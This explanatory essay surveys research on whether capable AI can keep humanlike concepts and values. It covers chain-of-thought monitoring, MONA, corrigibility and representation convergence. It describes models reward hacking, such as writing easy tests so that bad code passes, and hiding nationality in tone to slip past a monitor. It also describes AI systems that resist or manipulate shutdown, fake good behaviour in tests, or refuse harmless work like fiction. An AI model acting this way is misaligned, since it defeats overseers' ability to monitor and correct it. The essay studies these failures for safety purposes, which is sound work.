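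They prove a version of this for an idealised imitator, which considers every computer program that might explain a person's behaviour and favours the short ones. For any theory of how Anna behaves, there is a rival theory on which she behaves identically until something happens for the first time, such as snow in July, and then does whatever earns the most reward. If it has never snowed in July, nothing Anna has done can rule the rival out. Describing the rival takes only a slightly longer program, so the imitator has to give it some weight. A system anchored to this imitator can wait for the snow and then pursue reward at a modest penalty, even if the real Anna would never do so. More data about Anna barely helps, because there will always be some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

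Cohen and colleagues also tried this with a real language model. It played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a student's replies sounded, while an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. They capped the total KL divergence from an ordinary model over each conversation. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The teacher still often said nothing when the cap was 10. A divergence of 10 is enough for a model to always do something that the ordinary model would do with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers would ignore a student even that often.

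The experiment shows that a small divergence from a model of people doesn't guarantee humanlike behaviour, although silence is a mild failure and the mathematical result concerns an imitator that nobody could build. Cohen and colleagues suggest instead an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible theory of the person, and asks for help when the theories differ too much. They didn't know how to build one efficiently, and they accept that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

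### Keeping reasoning in human language

An anchor applies to what a system does, but some researchers also want to keep the system's reasoning in human language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that current models offer a rare opportunity to do this, for two reasons.

Hard tasks force models to write their thinking down. Nearly all leading language models pass information in one direction through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and then processes its own writing. You can probably add two small numbers in your head, but you would want paper to multiply two six-digit ones. Similarly, a model can do a few steps internally, but a long enough series has to pass through its chain of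 thought. Pretraining also gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do, so people can usually follow what they write.

The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Models that cheat on a task have often written something like "Let's hack" beforehand. An overseer, usually another AI system, can look for such passages and stop the model or alert a person.

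A model's need to write out its reasoning should be a better safeguard than a habit of doing so. A model with something to hide might drop the habit, but if it needed to write, stopping would make it less capable. If the most dangerous plans require long reasoning, some of that reasoning has to appear in the text.

Korbak and colleagues draw only limited conclusions from this. The text might include only the innocent part of a model's reasoning, or use ordinary words with private meanings. Some harmful acts require little reasoning, and models may come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Heavy use of RL could also make the text less readable, because rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep it in plain English. Developers could also adopt new designs that let models reason at length without words.

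They therefore recommend that developers measure monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and consider it when deciding what to train and release. For example, if a model's reasoning became harder to monitor during training, developers could go back to an earlier version, though they would lose whatever ability the model had gained since then.

Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding models for clear and sensible reasoning could make that reasoning less faithful, since a model might learn to write what the overseer likes and reach its answer some other way. They also think that such rewards might make models reason more safely, and that nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

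### Rewarding steps instead of results

The research organisation Ought (2022) argues for judging AI by how it works instead of by what it achieves. Someone who wonders whether iron supplements would help her, for example, can look for relevant studies, discard the badly designed ones and combine the rest. She can trust her conclusion because each step made sense, without waiting years to see what happens to her health. Judging the process matters for decisions whose results take decades to arrive, and because a system rewarded for results may learn to fake them.

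Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary RL, a system chooses the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises its immediate reward $r$ plus $V$, the total reward it can expect afterwards. MONA replaces $V$ with $A$, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

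$$\text{ordinary RL: } r(s,a) + V(s') \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r(s,a) + A(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the situation after the action. A system trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but it has no incentive to learn a plan whose steps don't look useful to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then bad programs that passed them. Checking each test for correctness would not have revealed the problem. With MONA, the model scored lower in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

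In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had arranged the data so that knowing the nationality would raise the model's score. Ordinary RL taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality, so it did not earn the extra points.

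MONA depends on the overseer judging steps before seeing their results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated results instead, the model again found a way to use nationality. A real overseer would also make mistakes. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to imitate this in a small simulated world where a system can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, a system trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. His best system never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. He attributes this to training for only about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. A system that rarely manages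 to do anything has few chances to cheat, so his result is weak evidence that imperfect overseers are safe.

Farquhar and colleagues believe that MONA could produce superhuman systems, because people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of. But they say AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach this way, because its benefits surprised human experts. They advise against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited harm. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user.

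Byrnes expects the loss of performance to be much larger for very advanced AI, though it may be zero for weaker systems. He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, every time he writes an email, that the world will end when he presses Send and that his boss will then judge him on that email alone. The employee would care what his boss thought of the email but not what happened after he sent it. If a good step depended on months of earlier work, his boss could not judge it properly without going through much of that work again.

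Byrnes also points out that one step could contain five hours of thinking that nobody sees. He would worry much less if developers allowed only a little hidden thinking in each step, but then he would doubt that the system could do much useful work.

A loss of performance is harder to accept when competitors don't share it. Ought concedes that developers can almost always do better on a single measure by training the whole system on its final results, but the system's parts then stop having separate meanings that people can understand. In image recognition and language, systems trained this way have already replaced more structured ones. Ought hopes that trouble with early advanced AI will persuade people to switch to systems built from understandable steps for the most important uses, if those systems are good enough by then. This seems plausible where failures are obvious, but less likely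 where a failure looks like a success, as it did with the easy tests, because the company with the more dangerous system will then seem to have the better one.

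## The view that strange minds can still behave safely

Keeping an AI's thinking close to human thought reduces its performance and may not work, so developers could end up with very capable systems that have strange motives. Carlsmith thinks such systems might still be safe enough to use. He calls motives humanlike if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any person has them. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have humanlike motives if its idea of a paperclip matched ours, yet it could still be dangerous. Carlsmith is interested in the opposite case, a system with strange motives that does no great harm.

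### Running the world or following instructions

How strange an AI can safely be depends on what people want from it. Yudkowsky distinguishes a sovereign AI from a corrigible one. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so they could let it shape the whole future without correcting it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but somehow doesn't kill everyone and take over. Most researchers use "corrigible" more narrowly, for a system that accepts correction and shutdown. Carlsmith's goal is close to this narrower sense. He wants AI that follows instructions without going rogue. Going rogue would include resisting shutdown, stopping people from changing its values and taking over the world.

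The usual view is that a sovereign AI's values would have to be exactly right. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on one reason. When a system's goal leaves something out, the system will often push that thing to an extreme. Suppose that an AI divides a city's budget of 100 between transport, $x$, and parks, $y$, and that the residents' welfare is

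$$\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$$

The best split is 50 each. An AI whose goal omits parks will spend nothing on them, and the residents will lose about 29% of the welfare they could have had. But an AI that values parks 10% too little will spend about 55 on transport and 45 on parks, and the residents will lose only about 0.1%. So the damage depends a lot on the kind of error. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen anyone work out the general argument rigorously, and he finds remarks like Russell's insufficient. He still accepts the conclusion for systems that pursue long-term goals extremely hard.

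Another of his reasons not to build a sovereign AI is that it would take over even if its values were perfect. People quarrel and make mistakes, so an AI that wanted the best possible future would have good reason to take control from them, though it would do good things afterwards.

Following instructions is a much smaller job. You can trust a gardener with your roses without trusting him to run the country or agreeing with him about what it should be like.

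### From odd behaviour to catastrophe

According to Carlsmith, a system with alien motives will behave oddly on some inputs unlike those in its training, but this leads to catastrophe only if the system meets such an input when it could do serious damage and responds by seeking power. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from strange drives mostly shows that AI systems will generalise imperfectly, and does too little to establish either condition.

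He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training and testing but differs from it elsewhere. If schmonesty counts fiction as lying, the AI would refuse to write a novel, which is odd but not dangerous. If schmonesty permits false statements to machines, the difference wouldn't matter while only people questioned the AI, but it would matter a great deal once developers had another AI monitor it. People's concepts of honesty differ too. You could trust either of two friends with your savings even if they disagreed about whether it is dishonest to praise a terrible present.

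Even a system that wants power might not try to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a complicated mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it could always do slightly better by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, but not necessarily enough. It might be fairly content with what it gets by behaving well, strongly averse to the methods required, or afraid of the consequences of failure.

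Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that taking over would be so easy for an AI that any benefit would make it worthwhile. That might be true for a superintelligence. But if a system is only somewhat more capable than people, developers can limit what it can access and make a takeover attempt likely to fail, so safety doesn't depend entirely on the system's motives.

### How far an AI agent resembles an image classifier

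Carlsmith compares two tasks. In one, a system looks at a set of pictures and chooses one that contains a cat. In the other, it looks at a set of possible actions and chooses one that fits a common-sense reading of its instructions. Image classifiers do well at the first task even on pictures unlike those they were trained on, though they can fail on doctored images. Carlsmith suspects that the second task isn't very different in principle, provided the training examples are accurate and the system isn't trying to deceive its testers.

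Image classifiers work, even though any limited set of training examples fits many different rules. The comparison is therefore a good answer to the general argument that this fact alone prevents training from ever producing reliable behaviour in new cases.

But a classifier doesn't plan or act. People can correct the label if a classifier mislabels a cat, but they may not get a chance to correct the mistake if an agent wrongly decides that it may copy itself onto computers its developers don't control. Carlsmith agrees that AI that could destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard of reliability. A classifier also has no reason to behave well in tests and badly afterwards, whereas an agent with goals might. Carlsmith is very worried about this possibility, but he sets it aside in his comparison.

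Another difference is that a planner searches for its own options, while a classifier takes whatever pictures people give it. Suppose an AI correctly rejects all but one in 10,000 of the harmful plans it considers. If it considers 100 such plans, there is about a 1% chance that it will accept at least one. If it considers 100,000, it will accept about ten. A more capable planner can consider more plans, so it needs a more accurate sense of what its instructions allow. The pictures that fool classifiers are also rare among ordinary photographs, but people find them by searching.

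Carlsmith has a partial answer. He expects that producing the most catlike image possible requires a more accurate concept of a cat than recognising one does. He hopes that an AI would use its rules to sort options, as a classifier uses its concept of a cat. An honest person, for example, rules out lies and then decides what to say on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing she could say.

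But those other grounds might push her towards the boundary of what counts as a lie. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that small errors in a rule are a real problem when the rule has to restrain some other goal. He thinks they might matter less if the AI pursued the goal only because its instructions told it to. An AI that began to misunderstand its instructions would then also lose its reason to pursue the goal, and would become useless instead of dangerous. This is plausible if the AI becomes generally confused, but less so if it still understands the goal perfectly and misunderstands only the limits.

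### Permitted routes to a forbidden end

People will want some AI systems to achieve difficult goals over long periods. Suppose someone tells an AI to make her a lot of money over the next ten years without breaking the law. Some of the most profitable options may be illegal, so the AI has a reason to look for similar options that the law doesn't forbid. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. If developers train the AI not to lie, it might mislead people with true statements, or build another AI that lies for it.

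Carlsmith expects things to go badly if developers try to make some rules absolute. An AI that must never lie might become obsessed with the risk that something it says will count as a lie, and the safest course would be to say nothing. But if the rule has too little weight, the AI will break it when enough is at stake. His best guess is that rules should have a large but limited weight, which developers would have to get roughly right.

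More humanlike values wouldn't remove the risk of AI takeover. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for expecting a takeover also applies to a system that follows human ideals of duty and virtue perfectly, if it has enough ways to take over, because it would choose one that broke none of its rules.

Shutdown is a particularly awkward case. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), which reproduces more of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes years of attempts at a very simple version of it. Let $U_1$ measure how well the AI has followed its instructions and $U_2$ how cleanly it has shut down. The AI should pursue $U_1$ until someone presses a button, then switch to $U_2$. An AI that cares only about $U_1$ will try to protect itself from the button, because shutting down would lower its score. So a programmer might give it a combined goal:

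$$V = \begin{cases} U_1 & \text{if nobody has pressed the button} \\ U_2 & \text{if somebody has} \end{cases}$$

If the AI expects 10 points for carrying on and 4 for shutting down, it still has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. The programmer could rescale the scores so that both options are worth 10, and the AI would then have no preference. But if the work later goes badly and carrying on is worth only 7, the AI has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button, because shutting down is still worth 10.

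MIRI held workshops on the problem with several mathematicians, and nobody found a good solution. An AI made unsure about what people want might defer to its owner at first, but it would have a reason to scan her brain to find out what she wanted, and it could stop deferring once it knew. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that corrigibility is "anti-natural" for a capable mind, because the kind of thinking it uses to get around technical obstacles also lets it get around safeguards.

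Carlsmith thinks this research has focused too much on agents that try to maximise a fixed score over the whole future. He would prefer an AI that checks whether each action follows the instructions and rejects any that don't. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't lie today even if her honesty will lead her to tell five lies next week. Similarly, the AI would obey an order to shut down even though it couldn't obey any orders afterwards, because it isn't trying to maximise the number of orders it obeys.

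Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will come to maximise a consistent score, because others could exploit them if they didn't. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each swap and end up where it started. Carlsmith replies that an agent can have consistent preferences at any one time even if they change later, and that being exploitable in this way might do it little harm. People who want to succeed usually gain more from charisma and energy than from making their preferences perfectly consistent.

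This is a good reply to the button problem, but it doesn't remove the conflict the problem was meant to illustrate. An AI that is working hard to make money for ten years still has some reason to treat shutdown as an obstacle. A commenter on the essay expects training to aim most of an AI's planning at results and to add rules only as an outer layer, which the AI might get around as it became smarter. Whether that happens depends on how training works in practice. People are an ambiguous precedent. Many of them keep to rules even when doing so hurts them a lot, and, as Carlsmith notes, they aren't trying to kill everyone. But they generally won't accept death or brainwashing because somebody else thinks their values need correcting.

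### Is corrigibility as fragile as value?

Researchers have sketched an argument that slightly wrong values, pursued hard enough, lead to a nearly worthless world. Carlsmith says he has seen no similar argument about corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that if one set of rules keeps an AI safe, a slightly different set that produces identical behaviour in every test would probably lead the AI to seize power. The lack of such an argument is only weak evidence that corrigibility is robust, but it means pessimists can't simply transfer their conclusion about values to corrigibility.

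Paul Christiano has gone further and argued that near misses might correct themselves. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* explains that an agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so an error in its values will tend to persist. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what those are. It would therefore help people fix its mistakes, so each generation could be better than the last.

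Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that people would find the mistakes that matter. He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. She will soon find leaks and poor steering. Once she has fixed everything that goes wrong on the lake, she can't learn from more tests there what a storm does to rusty bolts. She needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to predict that.

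An AI that has behaved safely might stop doing so after it has completed ten large research projects, helped to redesign itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen compares it to a person whose habits please her parents and teachers, but who later examines those habits and finds that she doesn't endorse them all. She couldn't have warned anyone, because she didn't know this would happen. An AI that wanted to help would likewise have to guess how it was going to change. Developers could train away any bad behaviour they noticed, but this might only teach the AI to pass their tests, and they would then have lost the evidence that something was wrong.

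Gillen concludes that this approach is "near guaranteed to fail". That seems too confident, since he bases it on rough estimates of how many hidden flaws an AI could have, and he admits that looking for such flaws could lead him to overestimate the risk. A commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with doubts they could report at each stage. Gillen accepted that such gradual change might sometimes give people time to intervene, though he still expects many changes to be too fast or too messy to catch.

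Much depends on how different the situations where an AI could go rogue are from those where it was trained and tested. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the difference to be enormous, because nearly every choice a superintelligence makes would be extreme by the standards of its training, just as most modern food is extreme compared with what our distant ancestors could eat. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to keep the difference small. They could make a system more capable only while it had no way to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work. If people check 1% of an AI's tasks and it can't tell which, the other 99% are no less familiar to it than the ones they check.

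These precautions would help most with a moderately capable system that has few dangerous options and does work people can judge. In that case, corrigibility looks less fragile than value, because a small error would probably make the system less useful before making it dangerous. They would help much less with a system that keeps redesigning itself or whose work nobody can judge. A company in a hurry might also skip the precautions.

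### A temporary measure

Carlsmith wouldn't want to rely on any of this for long. He says it "seems extremely dangerous" to trust that smarter-than-human AI with strange drives will turn down chances to gain power over people. He hopes for intermediate systems that would follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 but could do much of the research on AI safety. People could then use these systems to find a better way to build more advanced ones, preferably before anyone had to trust a superintelligence that nobody understood.

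Developers have to be confident that an AI isn't faking good behaviour in tests, and that its good behaviour will carry over from situations where it can't do much harm to ones where it can. Strange motives would make both harder to judge if developers couldn't predict how those motives apply in a new case. Carlsmith thinks the second problem could be quite hard even if the AI isn't faking anything.

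Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, after writing the essay, to help design the character of its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in ordinary language the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants the models to have, and the company uses it in training. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* objects that the document asks an AI to defer to people because nobody has solved the technical problem of making sure that it will. The objection is reasonable, although Carlsmith doubts that studying the kind of agent in the button problem is the right way to find a solution.

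Instructions in ordinary language also work only if an AI understands them roughly as people do. Carlsmith's plan relies on this, because the instructions themselves have to rule out the dangerous ways of going rogue. An AI with an odd idea of "shut down" might stop one copy of itself and leave another running. So even on this view, an AI can be strange in many ways but must share the human concepts its instructions use.

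## The view that capable minds come to share concepts

Optimists think that as AI systems become competent, they may learn the shared concepts that instructions rely on with little extra work. Machines and people have to make sense of the same world, and if that world makes some concepts far more useful than others, any capable mind should find them. A system could then use strategies that no person would think of and still have concepts that people recognise.

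### Concepts that the world favours

John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) gives the example of a sealed box of balls that bounce around without losing energy. A list of every ball's position and speed would soon be useless, because a tiny error in one ball's speed changes which ball it hits next, and after enough collisions nobody could say where anything was. The number of balls, the size of the box and the total energy stay the same, and they are all that anyone outside the box can use to predict what it will do. Physicists describe a gas in much the same way. An alien physicist would have good reason to pick the same quantities, because the collisions wipe out all other useful information.

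The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most physical systems have a short summary containing all the information about them that is relevant far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. This would help with alignment because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than the positions of atoms. A goal worth giving an AI has to refer to such things, so the AI needs concepts for them.

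Wentworth presented this as a claim to test and noted that the tools for testing it did not yet exist. The claim is more plausible for some concepts than for others. Trees differ sharply from their surroundings, so almost any observer on Earth would notice them. Betrayal depends on how human minds work, as do many of the concepts that matter most to human values. The concept of betrayal would still help a system predict people, which is a good reason to expect it in language models but not in a system that learned only physics. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* adds that people invent some concepts for a particular activity. For example, nobody would arrive at the idea of a chess pawn by studying small pieces of wood. An AI that took up its own activities would probably also invent concepts for them that people would have had no reason to form.

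### How to compare two networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on the same statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world.

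A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of that input. The numbers in two networks don't correspond to each other, but researchers can check whether both networks treat the same things as similar. Suppose you have 1,024 photographs with captions. You give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model that has never processed a picture. For a photograph of a beagle, you find the ten other photographs that the vision model represents most similarly. You then find the ten captions that the language model represents most like the beagle's caption, and count how many items are on both lists. If $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, the score for all $n$ items is

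$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Identical lists give a score of 1, and random lists of ten give about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text tended to match vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also resembled each other more. The researchers suggest three causes: few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

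They also prove that some networks would converge in an idealised world. These networks learn to judge whether two observations, $a$ and $b$, occurred close together. At best, such a network makes the similarity between them equal, up to a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a\,|\,b)}{P(a)}$$

If butter appears in 2% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with toast, it is ten times as common in scenes with toast as in scenes overall. If every scene had exactly one photograph and one sentence, this ratio would be the same in the photographs and the sentences, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

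In practice, one photograph fits many captions, and Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could express a belief in freedom of speech. Even the best-matched pair of language and vision models scored only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

### What later tests found

Part of the trend is an artefact of network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks describe each item with more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even between unrelated networks. Larger networks also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score by chance. To correct for both effects,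 Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the overall arrangement of the items, but stayed near 0.85 when they counted shared neighbours instead.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. Its test is like checking whether two maps of the same country give the same shortest set of roads connecting all the towns. More capable models agreed more about which towns to connect. The models agreed much less about how long each road was.

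A larger collection of pictures is a harder test. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of one car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. With millions of pictures, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Vision and language models also still agreed about broad categories. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail doesn't explain the whole gap. Among recent language models, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched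 vision models more closely.

Similarity scores can mislead in other ways. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a very small language model scored as more similar to vision models than every much larger language model in the study when each scene had a single caption. It fell behind one family of larger models on one dataset after a correction for the quirks of individual captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot show what a network represents. Two networks might both group pictures of dogs together, even if one responds to dogs and the other to anything on a lead. Testing how the networks use these representations in a task would be more informative.

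The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which different networks learn similar broad categories but arrange the details differently. It's also unclear how much of this agreement comes from the world itself, because people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Networks trained on such data could agree because they all learned from us, and a system that learned mainly from its own experiments might not agree with them.

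### Olah's curve

Sharing concepts with people should also make a network's internals easier to understand. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) describes a conjecture by Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, about how interpretable networks are as they become more capable. Hubinger warns that this is his own interpretation of what Olah believes.

The simplest models are easy to interpret. A formula that predicts a house's price from its size and age has one number for each, and the effect of each number is easy to see. Somewhat larger networks are confusing because they have too little capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled versions. One part of a network might respond to dogs, but also to some cats and a few rugs. As networks improve, their concepts become clearer. Olah found InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, easier to interpret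 than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. He expects this trend to continue until about human level. After that, he thinks networks will become harder to interpret again because they will use concepts that are just as precise but alien to people.

There is some direct evidence for the rising part. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Olah for its podcast, reports that he and his colleagues found that image classifiers all seem to develop the same simple elements in their early layers, and that these may also exist in the human visual cortex. The fall is more speculative. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that it probably wouldn't extend to everyday concepts, since there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. Hubinger suggests that the fall may apply only to people working without help, and that an overseer with AI assistance could keep up. People may also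 be able to learn some of the new concepts, as chess grandmasters have from a superhuman program.

A single curve is probably too simple. One system could have muddled concepts in one subject, human ones in another and alien ones in a third. Its overseers would then need to know which kind it was using in each subject, and if they found it clear in most subjects, they might be too confident about the rest.

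### Vision models that became less like us

Some evidence from vision suggests that networks start to diverge from people earlier than Olah's curve would suggest. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The human data came mainly from an online game in which players marked the parts of a picture that would best help a partner recognise the object. For each network, the researchers found the pixels that most affected its answer and measured how well they matched the human data, on a scale where 100% is the match between two groups of people.

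People mostly chose the faces of animals and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings. The closest match between a network and people was 38%. The most accurate network labelled 85.8% of the pictures correctly, but its match with people was 22%, no better than that of a network that labelled 63% correctly. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, more accurate networks tended to use strategies less like people's.

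*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes a similar reversal in comparisons with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Networks became better at predicting how the neurons would respond until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. In a related analysis of hundreds of networks, 111 matched people at recognising objects and four did better. One of the four, from 2023, predicted the monkeys' neural responses no better than a much weaker network from 2019.

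Other work points towards convergence. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) broke the representations of many different networks into separate dimensions and compared them with scans of human brains. The dimensions that most networks shared were also the most brainlike, and keeping fewer than ten of them barely changed a network's similarity to the brain. The two findings are compatible if networks learn a common core that resembles human vision and the most accurate ones then add other strategies to it.

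Those tricks may not be necessary. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with an extra penalty:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{recognition loss} + \lambda \times \text{difference from the human map}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the human map influences training. All four networks came to use features more like those humans use, and they were more accurate than the same designs with ordinary training. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that six networks trained this way also predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons better than any of the 135 other networks they tested.

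Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) studied judgements of similarity in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. People looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. In one version of the test, people agreed with each other 89.21% of the time. After training on humanlike judgements, the models agreed with the majority even more often.

These results count against the claim that making a model think more like a human always makes it less competent, since Fel and colleagues made models both more humanlike and more competent. But people decided which ImageNet labels are correct, so a model gains little there by seeing things people can't. The penalty might hurt performance much more in a task where the best features are ones no person uses, such as a pattern in a medical scan that doctors have never noticed.

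A strategy can also be less human without being less legible. Some of the networks recognised objects partly by the watermarks on the photographs. No person would do that, but the strategy is easy to understand once someone has spotted it.

### Whether the match should last

In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026), one of the four researchers who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, argues that developers shouldn't expect or always want AI to keep resembling the brain. He accepts that resemblance is a useful sign of competence while a system is weaker than people. A robot that walks like a person, for example, is probably walking well. Once a system is better than people, he thinks, forcing it to process information as they do would limit it to human performance. His main example is AlphaGo's 37th move, which had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. He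 still wants brainlike models for studying the brain, but would judge other systems by whether they achieve what people want, such as new cures.

This is less of a change of mind than it seems. The Platonic hypothesis is that networks converge on a representation of reality. Human brains represent only the parts of reality that helped our ancestors survive. Networks could therefore become more like us for a while, because we represent much of the world correctly, and then become less like us but still similar to each other as they learned the rest. Cheung mentions physics that our brains evolved to ignore.

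The 37th move is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. It shows that a system can choose an action people would reject, but a surprising action doesn't require a new concept, just as a surprising sentence doesn't require a new word. Cheung proposes judging systems by their results, but this works better for a cure that can be tested in a clinical trial than for a country's financial regulations, whose effects might stay unclear for decades.

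### Understanding a value without holding it

Even if capable systems share our broad concepts, they may differ from us on the details that values often depend on. A medical AI could agree with doctors about nearly every case of consent and still treat a frightened patient's silence as agreement. Shared concepts also wouldn't guarantee honest answers. An AI asked where a diamond is may understand diamonds and still report what people would believe about its location instead of where it is.

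Shared concepts also wouldn't determine what a system wants. A con artist can understand honesty and still deceive people. A better grasp of a concept can make bad motives more dangerous. A poacher and a ranger have much the same concept of an elephant, but the poacher may know more about where elephants sleep, which helps him kill them.

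## Do the strongest players have to abandon human strategies?

A capable system can share our concepts and still act on them in ways that no person would. The argument that superhuman competence conflicts with humanlike values starts from the claim that the best-performing systems act this way. Board games are a good place to test the claim because programs have outplayed the best people at chess and Go for years, ratings show how strong each player is, and websites have stored millions of human games. Researchers can therefore measure how often a program chooses the move that a person chose.

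### Learning Go with and without human games

The most famous non-human move was AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed the stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals thought sensible so early in a game, and commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and many professionals came to admire the move.

Yet AlphaGo started by copying people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that one of AlphaGo's neural networks first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. The network suggested moves, and a search explored what might follow from them. The search could still choose a move that the network rated very unlikely, so learning from people first did not keep AlphaGo within human strategy.

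Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, starting with random play against itself. Before each move it ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, and training then adjusted its network to predict the move the search selected and the winner of the game. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

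To find out what human games would have added, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict human players' moves. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

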